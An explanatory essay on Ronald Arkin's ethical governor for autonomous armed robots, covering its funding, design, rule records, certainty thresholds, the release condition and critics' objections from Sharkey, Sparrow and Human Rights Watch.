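# Arkin's ethical governor: why it withholds lethal force and does not originate it

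## Arkin's project and the ideas it rests on

The ethical governor is a software component for armed robots that can attack targets without a human operator approving each shot. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed it with colleagues between 2006 and 2009. It sits between the robot's controller and its weapons. Whenever the controller generates a lethal action, the governor checks it against encoded rules. It allows the attack only if the laws of war do not forbid it and the rules of engagement, a military authority's orders on the use of force in a given operation, require it. Arkin's group built a prototype and tested it on a simulated drone with hypothetical weapon data.

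### Funding and publications

The US Army Research Office paid for the work, which Arkin proposed in 2006. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that the grant was $300,000 over three years. The plan was to survey opinion in the first year, design the system in the second, and implement and test it in the third. Arkin told the magazine that the idea had been "a hard sell", and the magazine reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use the system. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin described the aim as an artificial "conscience", meaning software that limits what a robot may do.

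The design appeared in three main publications. Arkin's 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior* (GIT-GVU-07-11), sets out the motivation, formal notation and planned architecture. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, found it fascinating and long, at 117 pages, and quoted its closing summary, where Arkin calls these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". A 2009 paper that Arkin wrote with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan describes the prototype governor the group actually programmed, which is narrower than the 2007 plan in some places and more specific in others. The book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* came out in May 2009.

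The opinion survey, which closed in October 2007, asked robotics researchers, policymakers, military personnel and the general public about lethal robots. Arkin reported that 56% of participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, in open warfare or in covert operations, and 66% wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. He also reported that 59% thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical. Arkin read this as a partial admission that ethical behaviour may matter more than human control. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who already liked robots, and only 11% were women, so the percentages are a poor guide to public opinion. Still, the idea of a robot that declines to attack had some support among the people Arkin asked, even though most of them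 disliked the idea of a robot that kills.

### The hypothesis

Arkin argues for building such a machine by comparing it with human soldiers. He told The New York Times in November 2008 that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can," a statement Routledge reprints on its page for his book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a later article drawn from the book, he expected the robots to be imperfect but to kill fewer civilians and destroy less civilian property than soldiers do in comparable circumstances.

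He gave six reasons there:

- A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it is looking at.
- Its sensors may come to exceed human senses, for instance with radar that penetrates walls.
- Designers can leave out the fear and anger that cloud a soldier's judgment.
- A robot need not fall into "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case where this probably played a part.
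- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can before it fires.
- Working alongside soldiers, it could watch for violations by anyone and report them, and its presence alone might discourage some.

Some of these reasons are more secure than others. Designers decide whether a robot values its own survival, so the first reason holds for almost any machine. The reasons about sensing and information are forecasts. Arkin listed the ability to tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" still open, and without that ability a robot would still shoot the wrong people, even with no anger or fear.

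Arkin's main evidence for the human side of the comparison was a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% of them reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, when it was not necessary. 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought troops owed noncombatants dignity and respect, and 17% of the whole group agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. More than a third said torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life or to get important information about insurgents. Just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission.

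In the same report, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Over a quarter of soldiers and a third of marines did not agree that their officers and NCOs had made it clear that they must not mistreat noncombatants. Most had received ethical training, yet 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines had faced ethical situations they did not know how to respond to. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

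The last of these results fits Arkin's argument best, since it ties misconduct to a state that a robot need not have. The rest show that soldiers fall well short of the rules. The results are self-reported, and several measure attitudes rather than acts, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate of war crimes. More importantly, the hypothesis compares robots with soldiers, but the survey covers only soldiers, so it provides no evidence about how often a robot would mistake a farmer for a fighter.

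Arkin also cites a 1947 account by Marshall of interviews with American soldiers from the Second World War, in which only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have long disputed Marshall's figures. If the finding is right, it is a reason to have a machine do the firing, but not to add a governor, which can only stop an attack that something else has started.

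Arkin has held to the hypothesis. His curriculum vitae, *Ronald Craig Arkin*, lists a 2015 magazine article titled "Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties, So Calling for a Ban Now Is Premature".

### The rules the robot has to obey

The laws of war are international rules on how wars may be fought, most of them in treaties such as the Geneva Conventions. They apply to every mission and change slowly. One of them forbids commanders to target civilian hospitals that care for the wounded and sick.

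Rules of engagement are narrower and shorter-lived than the laws of war. A military authority issues them for a given operation to set when and how its forces may use force. They might forbid a drone to attack enemy units outside a marked zone, even where the laws of war would allow it. They can also require force, as in an order to attack enemy convoys. The governor takes its requirements to attack from the rules of engagement and most of its bans from the laws of war.

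Four principles recur in Arkin's requirements for the robot. One is discrimination, which means telling combatants and military objects from civilians and protected objects. This is harder than recognising a uniform, because a soldier who surrenders, or who is wounded and out of the fight, stops being a lawful target even though he looks much the same as he did a minute earlier.

In law, military necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. The prototype represents it as a number from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for the military value of a target. For example, a small group of enemy soldiers in an area with no important targets rates a 2. This number comes from a person or the mission data, and the governor does not calculate it.

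Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage sought. Suppose a few enemy trucks stop beside a full apartment building. The trucks are a lawful target, and an attacker who has identified them correctly has satisfied discrimination, but destroying them with a bomb that brings down the building would violate proportionality. Unlike identifying a truck as military, which is a question of fact, judging proportionality requires somebody to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, and the two have no common unit.

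Double intention comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). An older doctrine, double effect, allows an attacker to cause civilian deaths that he foresees, provided that he does not intend them and that they are not out of proportion to the good he seeks. Walzer thought this too easy to satisfy, so he added that the attacker must also actively try to reduce the harm and accept risk to himself in doing so. His example comes from a memoir of the First World War, in which British soldiers clearing cellars in a French village shouted before throwing in grenades, in case civilians were hiding there. They did this even though the shout would also warn any German soldiers below. A robot has no life to lose, so taking such care puts the machine or the mission at risk instead. Arkin's first reason, that a robot need not protect itself, draws on the same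 fact.

### Where a proposal to fire comes from

Arkin placed the governor in a hybrid deliberative/reactive architecture, which combines planning with direct reactions to stimuli. The reactive part consists of behaviours, each of which maps a stimulus directly to a response. For example, an obstacle close on the left produces a turn to the right. This is fast because the robot does not plan or reason about the world first. Several behaviours can run at once, and the behavioural controller combines their outputs into a single response. In Arkin's notation, the controller in situation *Sᵢ* produces a response ρ from the set *P* of all responses the robot could make.

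The deliberative system is slower and works above the behaviours. It uses maps and other stored knowledge to plan the mission, and replans when something gets in the way. A drone's deliberative system might plan the route over a search area, while its behaviours keep it in the air and on course from moment to moment.

In this scheme, firing a weapon is another response to a stimulus, in this case an object that the robot's perception has classified as an enemy target. The behavioural controller therefore proposes the attack, during a mission that the deliberative system has planned. These two systems together form the targeting planner, and every proposal to attack originates there rather than in the governor. In demonstrations of the prototype, the controller followed a crude rule of proposing an attack on every enemy target the drone had identified. Arkin's group chose that default so that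 the governor would have attacks to stop, and said that a deployed system would probably have a more restrained controller.

### Forbidden, permissible and obligatory

The governor judges a proposed action using terms that Arkin took from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission. An action is forbidden if the rules exclude it, permissible if they do not, and obligatory if they require it. The governor encodes these distinctions in two kinds of constraint. A prohibition blocks a lethal action when the prohibition's conditions are true, and an obligation marks one as required when the obligation's conditions are true.

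Attacking the trucks is forbidden if they are so close to a hospital that any attack would damage it. If they are on an empty road inside the marked zone and no order mentions trucks, an attack is permissible but not obligatory. If an order says that enemy convoys must be engaged, attacking them on that road becomes obligatory.

Under most accounts of lawful killing in war, a soldier in the second case may choose whether to shoot. The governor releases a weapon only when the attack is obligatory and no prohibition applies, so it withholds fire when an attack is merely permissible. This makes it stricter than the law it encodes. How much stricter depends on whoever writes the orders, because an order broad enough to cover every enemy vehicle makes nearly every permissible attack obligatory.

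### The other components, and two questions

The governor was one of four components that Arkin recommended for the whole architecture:

- The ethical governor blocks an unacceptable lethal action after the controller has proposed it and before the weapon fires.
- Ethical behavioural control builds the constraints into the behaviours themselves, so that the controller never proposes a forbidden lethal action.
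- The ethical adaptor uses functions modelled on moral emotions, such as guilt, to change the robot's later behaviour if it has acted wrongly.
- The responsibility advisor tells human operators, before a mission, what they will answer for if they send the robot; Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a prototype.

In Arkin's design, the governor receives a proposed attack from elsewhere and either permits or withholds it. A Georgia Tech news note, *Ethical Guide for Robot Warriors in the Works* (2009), inaccurately described it as a package that "tells robots when and what to fire", which would make it the source of the attack. The first of two questions about the design is why Arkin gave the encoded rules to a component that withholds attacks, when he could have used the same rules to choose them. Any answer has to account for the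 fact that the governor in the 2007 report can also replace a proposed action with a different one, and that the 2009 prototype selects the weapon and the point from which the drone releases it.

The second question raises an objection to the design. If the governor checks only the proposals that reach it, the reasoning that selected this convoy, at this moment, as a target may never be reviewed. That depends on how much of the planner's judgment the governor accepts without checking, starting with the facts it uses to test each proposal.

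## The facts and rules the governor works from

The proposal that reaches the governor, ρ, is a command, such as to fire on a convoy. It does not show whether the vehicles belong to the enemy or what is beside them, so Arkin's design gives the governor four more inputs: the perceptual system's label for the target, a threshold that someone sets before the mission, intelligence from outside the robot, and a set of encoded rules.

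### Labels, certainty and thresholds

The perceptual system, the software that interprets the robot's sensor data, attaches a pair of values (*p*, λ) to each object that matters to the decision. *p* is a class such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ measures the certainty of that classification. If λ runs from 0 to 1, a man with a rifle at a roadblock might be labeled (combatant, 0.92).

Each class has a threshold, τ. The robot treats the target as sufficiently discriminated only if λ reaches τ, and otherwise may not attack. The man at the roadblock is eligible for attack if τ is 0.90 but not if it is 0.95. Because the thresholds are set for each mission, a commander can require more certainty over a town than over open desert.

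If λ is low, the robot can look again, perhaps by making another pass from a different angle. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner contrasted this with "shooting first and asking questions later" in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012).

Arkin's group also planned to connect the governor to the Global Information Grid, the US Defense Department's network for sharing military data, so that reports from other aircraft, soldiers or analysts could revise the robot's estimate. A report of refugees on a road, for example, should lower λ for a line of trucks there. In 2009 the group had not yet chosen a method for combining such reports with the robot's own readings, but expected it to be probabilistic.

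### From readings to true-or-false statements

The encoded rules work on statements that are either true or false, so a module called the evidence generator first converts the prototype's inputs into a list of such assertions. The inputs are the sensor data, the proposed action, the map of the area of operations and any outside reports. In one demonstration, the simulated drone found a muster, or gathering, of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The list included the assertions that the target was a muster, that the robot had discriminated it, that it was inside a kill zone (an area where the mission allows attacks), and that it was near a cultural landmark.

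The generator posts these assertions on a "blackboard", a shared store that the rule-checking part of the governor reads. Each time the controller submits a proposal, the generator recomputes the evidence and the governor tests the rules again. If a convoy drives towards a hospital, the assertion that it is near a medical facility can change from false to true between proposals.

The conversion discards the amount by which λ exceeds τ. If τ is 0.90, a target at 0.91 and a target at 0.999 produce the same assertion, "target is discriminated", and the rules cannot distinguish between them. Arkin's group gave no values of λ or τ for its demonstrations. In these, the drone simply recognised its targets with confidence, so the demonstrations tested how the governor handled facts that were already correct.

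The governor also treats ignorance about the target differently from ignorance about the surroundings. Doubt about the target blocks an attack, because the governor requires a positive finding that the robot has discriminated the target. A prohibition, however, blocks an attack only when its conditions are true. If a hospital is missing from the map and the sensors do not detect it, the governor never receives the assertion that would trigger the hospital rule, so the rule has no effect.

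### The constraint record

Each rule is a record with the same set of fields. The prototype's rule on cultural landmarks looks like this:

| Field | What it holds | Cultural-landmark rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A short name | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
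| Full description | The law or order behind the rule | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
| Classification | The principle the rule serves | None in the published example |
| Logical form | The conditions that trigger the rule | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The governor uses a rule's origin and two descriptions to report to the operator or the deliberative system why it allowed or stopped an attack, but does not use them in its reasoning. The active field lets a planner switch rules on or off for a mission and also marks an operator's override. The classification assigns the rule to military necessity, proportionality, discrimination, double intention or "other", and affects only the order in which the governor goes through the rules.

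The logical form determines the outcome. The prototype uses propositional logic for this form, joining simple statements with words such as AND, OR and NOT. In the example, the prohibition applies when both statements are true.

The logical form does not quite match the law in the full description. The law protects certain buildings from attack, whereas the logical form prohibits an attack on soldiers near one, even if the weapon would leave the building untouched. The designers also had to decide that a cemetery is a cultural landmark, although the underlying text refers to historic monuments and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. Someone also has to choose what distance counts as "proximity". These decisions make the robot more restrained than the text requires, but they do not follow from the text, and a programmer with other priorities could have written a looser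 rule under the same description.

### Two stores of rules

The governor stores its rules in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war and the rules of engagement that apply across missions, all of which are prohibitions. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current operation, which may be prohibitions, such as "do not attack enemy units outside the mission boundaries", or obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged".

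Changing the laws of war in the governor's long-term memory requires what Arkin's group called two-key permission. The term comes from controls that work only when two authorised people act together. The requirement is meant to keep a single officer from deleting a rule, such as the protection of hospitals, because it obstructs a mission. Mission rules change too often for two-key permission to be practical.

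The short-term store holds every obligation. The governor releases a weapon only when an obligation applies, so a robot with an empty short-term store cannot fire. This means the less protected store holds the only rules that can lead to an attack. In a chapter of UNODA (2017), a collection of papers from the United Nations disarmament office, Arkin describes the obligation as coming from a human commander. An officer who writes a reckless obligation cannot override a prohibition with it, because the governor checks the prohibitions first, but the officer can make the robot attack anything the prohibitions fail to cover.

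### What a threshold guarantees

If λ is calibrated, τ limits how many misidentified targets the robot should attack on average. Calibration means that 95% of the targets the perceptual system labels "combatant" with a certainty of 0.95 really are combatants, and likewise for every other value. If the robot attacks *n* targets with certainties λ₁ to λₙ, the expected number of misidentified targets is the sum of the terms (1 − λᵢ). Each λᵢ is at least τ, so the sum cannot exceed *n*(1 − τ). With τ at 0.95 and 200 attacks, the expected number of misidentified targets is at most ten.

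Calibration is useful but limited. It holds on average over many attacks and cannot identify which attacks are mistakes. It also depends on conditions staying close to those in which engineers checked it. Dust, unfamiliar clothing or an enemy who has learned what the software looks for can leave λ high while the error rate rises. The governor cannot detect this because it receives λ already computed.

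Setting the threshold is also a moral choice. A threshold of 0.95 accepts up to one wrong target in twenty. Raising it to 0.99 cuts the permitted error to one in a hundred but lets more real combatants go. The laws of war give no figure. Brehm (2019), in *Targeting people*, a policy note for the British organisation Article 36, describes a duty of effort, under which attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that targets are not protected. A robot that reaches τ on its first pass and attacks, despite having time and fuel for a second, may therefore meet its threshold and still breach the law.

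### The same classifier in a crowd

A figure such as "95% accurate" is usually not a calibrated λ, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians. A drone carries it over a crowd of 2,000 people, of whom 100 (5%) are combatants and 1,900 are civilians.

The classifier correctly flags 95 of the 100 combatants. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 1,900 civilians, which is another 95 people. In total it flags 190 people as combatants, and half of them are civilians. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

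P(civilian | flagged) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.5

The classifier is as accurate as claimed, but civilians outnumber combatants by nineteen to one, so wrongly flagging a small share of civilians produces as many flags as correctly flagging most combatants.

The governor's result depends on which number the engineers use as λ. If they use the classifier's accuracy, 0.95, and the commander has set τ at 0.95, all 190 people meet the threshold. If λ takes the make-up of the crowd into account, it is 0.5 for each of them, and nobody meets it. Arkin describes λ as a measure of certainty, which fits the second reading better, but the governor would accept either number.

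For 95% of the flagged people in this crowd to be combatants, the classifier would have to flag no more than 5 of the 1,900 civilians, an error rate of about 0.26% instead of 5%. A second, different sensor could achieve the same result. If it examined the 190 flagged people with the same accuracy, and its errors were independent of the first sensor's, it would confirm about 90 of the combatants and only about 5 of the civilians. This is the strongest argument for connecting the robot to outside intelligence, but it fails if both sources make the same mistake, such as taking a long tool for a rifle.

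The same classifier does far better along a stretch of front line where 90% of the people are combatants. Out of 2,000 people there, it would flag 1,710 combatants and 10 civilians, so fewer than 1% of the people it flagged would be civilians. To judge whether a robot discriminates well enough, a commander therefore needs to know roughly what share of the people in the area are combatants, as well as how accurate the classifier is.

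### Can a machine recognise a combatant?

Many critics think that no realistic λ would be good enough. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, made an early version of this case, arguing that no sensing system could tell civilians from combatants (Sharkey 2009). He added that a programmer could instruct a robot "if civilian, do not shoot", but the instruction would work only with a clear definition of a civilian, which the laws of war do not supply. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense to identify civilians, and the 1977 Protocol I defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. In a later article, Sharkey argued that even a machine with adequate sensors would lack the battlefield awareness and common sense that these decisions need. He still called the available sensing inadequate in a text from the EU Non-Proliferation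 and Disarmament Consortium (2018).

Some of this has dated. Current vision models can pick out a rifle, a uniform or a pair of raised hands in a photograph. They learned to do it from large numbers of examples, so a usable classifier no longer needs the explicit coded definition that Sharkey demanded. By 2025 both sides in Ukraine were flying attack drones that could lock on to a vehicle, usually one a person had chosen, and steer themselves to it after jamming had cut the pilot's link. But tracking a chosen vehicle is much easier than deciding whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his animals.

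Software that does label people has a less reassuring record. +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that Israeli officers had approved Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, after checking a sample of several hundred of its selections and finding about 90% of them correct. The Israeli military disputed this account of how it used the system. The 90% refers only to people the system had marked, so it is the kind of figure λ should be. Lavender worked from surveillance records, so its error rate can't be used to estimate a drone camera's.

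Human Rights Watch (2016) accepted that sensing and processing would probably improve, but argued that telling an active combatant from a civilian, or from an injured or surrendering soldier, also depends on judging what a person intends to do. Soldiers judge intention from behaviour and often get it wrong, and a machine might in principle learn from the same cues. The argument therefore shows that the task is hard, but not that machines must do worse at it than people. Settling that would require error rates for both in comparable situations, which neither Arkin nor his critics offered.

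Surrender is the hardest case because an enemy may not know the conventional signs, may be unable to make them, or may fake them. A mistake is also legally serious because, as Brehm notes, the rules prohibit fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. Arkin's algorithm reclassifies surrendered or wounded soldiers as noncombatants, but only after the perception system has detected the change.

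In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may still be acceptable if its targets have little time to surrender between launch and impact. Existing missiles cannot recognise surrender either. He worried more about machines that hunt on their own for long periods, because their targets have plenty of time to surrender and nobody is there to see it. Arkin's simulated drone, which flies a hunter-killer mission along a set path, is closer to those machines than to a missile.

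Arkin and colleagues assumed accurate discrimination in their research, but conceded that it is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They still expected machines to outdo soldiers eventually because of better sensors and faster processing. In his UNODA chapter, Arkin judged that battlefield use of ethical software was "likely a decade or two away", which would mean between 2027 and 2037.

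More sensors and faster processing help a robot see, but they help much less with working out what a raised arm means. Arkin's point that a robot need not protect itself is stronger, because it allows a high τ. The robot can wait for more evidence when waiting would be too dangerous for a soldier. Waiting only helps if more evidence is coming and the software can interpret it, and a commander must be willing to lose robots.

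The assumption is also easier to accept in some places than in others. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow argues that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics have usually admitted, at least in specific restricted domains, though he also defends the intuition that something remains wrong with it. Where nearly everything in view is a military object, as with warships far from any shipping lane, a moderately good classifier makes few mistakes about civilians because few are present. The prototype's second kill zone, by contrast, contained a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi.

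### Can rules hold the laws of war?

Even with perfect recognition, a programmer may not be able to write down what the law demands. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that moral judgment cannot be reduced to a list of rules that somebody without moral understanding could apply correctly in every case. If a machine can only follow such a list, it will sometimes go wrong where a person of good judgment would not. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) makes a similar argument about the law, whose rules it describes as complex and often dependent on subjective decisions. Its example is a soldier telling a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant by understanding the intentions behind the person's actions.

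In Arkin's view, the robot need only follow existing treaties and orders, not work out right and wrong for itself, because lawyers, diplomats and soldiers have already distilled the ethics of the battlefield into them. Arkin and colleagues argued that the laws of war and rules of engagement are fairly clear about what they require and forbid, so a simple logic is enough. They thought that health care or close personal relationships would need deeper moral reasoning. On this view, war is one of the easier places to start because states have already agreed to the rules.

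It is a good answer to one worry, that engineers would be inventing the robot's morality. It does less to show that the existing rules are precise enough to run as software, and Arkin himself has listed reasons to doubt that they are. In his UNODA chapter he cites four difficulties that researchers in machine ethics widely acknowledge:

- Ethical principles are usually very abstract.
- Their conditions are imprecise and can mean different things in different contexts.
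- The actions they call for may be just as vague.
- Several principles can apply at once and conflict.

The governor handles the last two problems fairly well. Its rules only have to settle whether an attack may go ahead, so vagueness about what to do matters less than it would for a robot nurse. When an obligation conflicts with a prohibition, the prohibition always takes priority. A lawyer might sometimes want a different result, but in those cases the robot errs by holding fire.

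Abstraction and imprecision are harder to avoid, and the prototype mostly moves them elsewhere. The logical forms look simple because terms like "discriminated" and "proximity" depend on difficult judgments made outside them. People made some of these judgments in advance, such as counting a cemetery as a landmark, and the perceptual system makes the rest, such as classifying a figure as a combatant. Human Rights Watch's frightened civilian would not present the governor with a difficult rule, because the governor would receive only a label and a value of λ. If the label was wrong, the governor would correctly apply the law to a misidentified person.

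A list of rules also has gaps, and in this design a gap can permit an attack. Suppose that an order requires the robot to engage enemy convoys, and that one convoy is carrying captured soldiers from the robot's own side. The trucks belong to the enemy, they are inside the kill zone, and there is no hospital or landmark nearby. A human pilot who saw the prisoners through the canvas would probably call off the attack without consulting a rule. The governor would need a written prohibition that covers the case and an evidence generator that can assert that prisoners are present. If either is missing, the obligation is true, every prohibition is false, and only the estimate of collateral damage could stop the attack, if it counts the prisoners at all.

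The people who write the rules can narrow such gaps by keeping obligations specific. An order to engage "armed convoys moving north on this road before noon" leaves less room for unforeseen cases than one that covers all enemy convoys, and the robot does not fire on anything outside its terms. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could reply that this moves the judgment to the person who drafts the order, who has to make it hours earlier and without seeing the trucks. They also argued that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons, which they thought matters morally when the act is killing. Better drafting would not answer that objection. Arkin's hypothesis is about how many civilians die and how often somebody breaks the law, so he could accept the point about reasons and still prefer the robot.

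## The test a lethal action must pass

The governor combines its facts and rules into one yes-or-no test. Arkin explained the theory in his 2007 report by sorting the robot's possible actions into sets, and his group later wrote the test as a short algorithm for the prototype.

### Sets of actions

Everything the robot could do in response to a situation belongs to the set *P*. Arkin marked off parts of *P* with subscripts. With single letters instead, the sets are:

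| Set | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | Every response the robot could make | Turning left |
| *L*, part of *P* | Responses that include lethal force | Bombing a convoy |
| *E*, part of *L* | Lethal responses that satisfy the encoded constraints | Bombing a convoy on an empty road when an order requires it |
| *U* = *L* − *E* | All other lethal responses | Bombing a convoy beside a hospital |
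| *M* = *P* − *U* | Permissible responses, meaning everything nonlethal plus everything in *E* | Turning left, or bombing the convoy on the empty road |

The governor must ensure that every response that reaches the robot's motors and weapons belongs to *M*. Membership depends on the situation as well as the command. Bombing a convoy can belong to *E* while the convoy is on an open road and to *U* ten minutes later, when it has reached a hospital.

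Arkin called the actions in *U* "unethical", but noted that the label concerns only lethal force under the encoded constraints. A lawful attack that no order requires falls into *U*, although deontic logic would class it as permissible. All nonlethal responses belong to *M* automatically. A drone that sends a convoy's position to an artillery battery has not fired a weapon itself, so the governor would have nothing to check.

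The sets can also change during a mission. The ethical adaptor, the component modelled on moral emotions, tracks guilt as a number that rises when the robot causes more harm than it predicted. In the version Arkin and colleagues describe, *E* becomes the empty set once this number passes a maximum. The robot then cannot fire again until people have reviewed what happened, unless an operator takes responsibility for overriding the restriction.

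### Five requirements

The 2007 report lists five conditions that the robot's controller has to meet:

- **Ethical situation requirement.** A lethal action may occur only in a situation that the constraints cover.
- **Ethical response requirement.** Only actions in *M* may go ahead.
- **Unethical response prohibition.** The design must stop every action in *U*. It can replace the action with no action, replace it with an acceptable one, or ensure that the controller never generates it.
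- **Obligated lethality requirement.** A lethal action may occur only if at least one constraint from the rules of engagement obliges the robot to use lethal force in that situation.
- **Jus in bello compliance.** The constraints must secure discrimination and proportionality, including double intention. (*Jus in bello* is the Latin name for the law on conduct in war.)

The obligated lethality requirement shapes the design most, because it forbids every attack until a rule requires one. Computer security engineers call this approach default deny and use it in firewalls that block all network traffic except the kinds a rule allows.

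Arkin described the ethical situation requirement as a form of closed-world assumption, which in computer science means treating anything a database does not contain as false. He applied the idea to permission, so the robot may not use lethal force in a situation its constraints do not cover. However, the prototype does not separately test whether its rules cover a situation. It relies on unforeseen cases not matching any obligation, and whether they match depends on how narrowly the orders are worded.

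### The algorithm as one condition

The prototype's algorithm is a loop that runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, the attack is a military necessity, and somebody has assumed responsibility. The responsibility advisor that Arkin and colleagues prototyped is meant to ensure that somebody assumes responsibility before the mission starts.

Inside the loop, the governor handles a proposed attack in four steps:

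1. It checks that the robot has discriminated the target sufficiently, which means that λ has reached τ.
2. It evaluates the active prohibitions and withholds the attack if any of them is true.
3. It evaluates the active obligations and withholds the attack if none of them is true.
4. It searches for a weapon and release point that keep the expected harm proportionate, and allows the attack if it finds them.

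The figure in which Arkin's group first published the algorithm goes straight from optimising proportionality to engaging the target, with no instruction for a search that fails. Their text makes clear that the governor then withholds the attack, and the 2012 version by Arkin and colleagues adds the missing branch. With that correction, the whole test is a single logical condition:

Release = *A* ∧ *N* ∧ *R* ∧ *D* ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ … ∨ *F*ₘ) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₙ) ∧ *Q*

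The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". *A* stands for authorisation, *N* for military necessity, *R* for responsibility and *D* for discrimination. *F*₁ to *F*ₘ are the conditions of the active prohibitions, and *O*₁ to *O*ₙ are those of the active obligations. *Q* is true if the search finds a proportionate way to attack.

Under the formula, if the evidence stays the same, adding a prohibition can only reduce the number of attacks that pass, and adding an obligation can only increase it. Someone auditing the robot before a mission should therefore look hardest at new obligations and at prohibitions that a planner has switched off. The simplicity of the logic is an advantage here, because complicated interactions with other rules can't obscure either kind of change.

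The order of the steps does not affect whether the weapon fires, because every part of the formula has to be true. A prohibition would block an obligatory attack even if the governor checked the obligation first. But the order does affect which reason the governor reports. If an attack is both forbidden and not required, the governor stops at the prohibition and reports that.

*N* is the least clear part of the condition. The prototype's scale for military necessity, which step 4 uses to decide how much collateral damage is acceptable, has no value for "no necessity", so somebody has to decide separately whether *N* is true. The published algorithm includes no way to do this.

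A software module called the constraint marshaller fetches the active rules from both memories and passes them to the constraint interpreter, which Arkin's group wrote in the programming language Lisp. The interpreter compares the rules with the assertions on the blackboard and sends the result to the lethality permitter, the gate between the controller and the weapons. Arkin's group described one message to suppress an attack and another to signal that one is permissible, but did not say what the gate does if neither arrives. The gate must stay shut in that case if the design is to forbid attacks by default.

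### Four cases

When the robot has discriminated the target and the three conditions of the loop hold, the prohibitions and obligations leave four possibilities. The examples use enemy trucks and an order to engage enemy convoys.

| | No obligation is true | At least one obligation is true |
|---|---|---|
| **No prohibition is true** | Withhold. The trucks are on an empty road, but nobody has given the order. | Go on to the proportionality search. The trucks are on an empty road and the order applies. |
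| **At least one prohibition is true** | Withhold. The trucks are beside a hospital and nobody has given the order. | Withhold. The trucks are beside a hospital and the order applies. |

Only one of the four cases can lead to an attack, and even then the search may fail. The governor is stricter than the law only in the top left case.

### When an order conflicts with the law

What follows is analysis of the published algorithm and not something that Arkin's group claimed for it. To a logician, the test looks redundant. In standard deontic logic, whatever is obligatory is also permissible:

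*O*(*a*) → ¬*F*(*a*)

If attacking the trucks is obligatory, it cannot be forbidden. A system that followed this logic would only need to check whether the attack was obligatory, and the case in the bottom right of the table could never occur.

The governor's two kinds of constraint can conflict because different people write them at different times. Lawyers and diplomats wrote the ban on attacking hospitals decades before the mission, while an officer wrote the order to engage convoys the week of the mission, probably expecting to find them on roads. Each rule is sensible, but they conflict when a convoy parks beside a hospital.

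A standard deontic system with both rules would have to conclude that the attack was forbidden and not forbidden. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including permission to fire. The governor avoids this by treating "obligation" and "prohibition" as labels on two lists of conditions, without assuming that the lists agree. Arkin's group described the design as a constraint satisfaction problem for the obligations, with the prohibitions as "inviolable constraints".

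An obligation in this sense is close to what the philosopher W. D. Ross called a *prima facie* duty, which holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross thought that people must judge in each case which duty is stronger. Arkin fixed the ranking in advance, so a valuable target never outweighs a prohibition. This makes the robot predictable, but it also makes badly drawn prohibitions absolute. An enemy who learns that the robot never attacks near a cemetery can park a rocket launcher there, even though a protected site can lose its legal protection if soldiers use it for military purposes.

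### An obligation permits an attack but does not start one

In the 2007 report, Arkin defined an obligation as a constraint that requires a behaviour to produce a lethal response in a given situation. The governor does not use obligations to require a lethal response. It runs only when the controller proposes a lethal action, so it never evaluates a situation in which the controller proposes nothing.

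Suppose a drone is under orders to engage enemy convoys. It recognises one on an empty road, where nothing forbids an attack, but flies past. The drone has disobeyed its orders, and the governor does nothing because it received no proposal to test. An operator who reads the governor's reports will find the attacks it stopped, but no record of required attacks that the drone never proposed.

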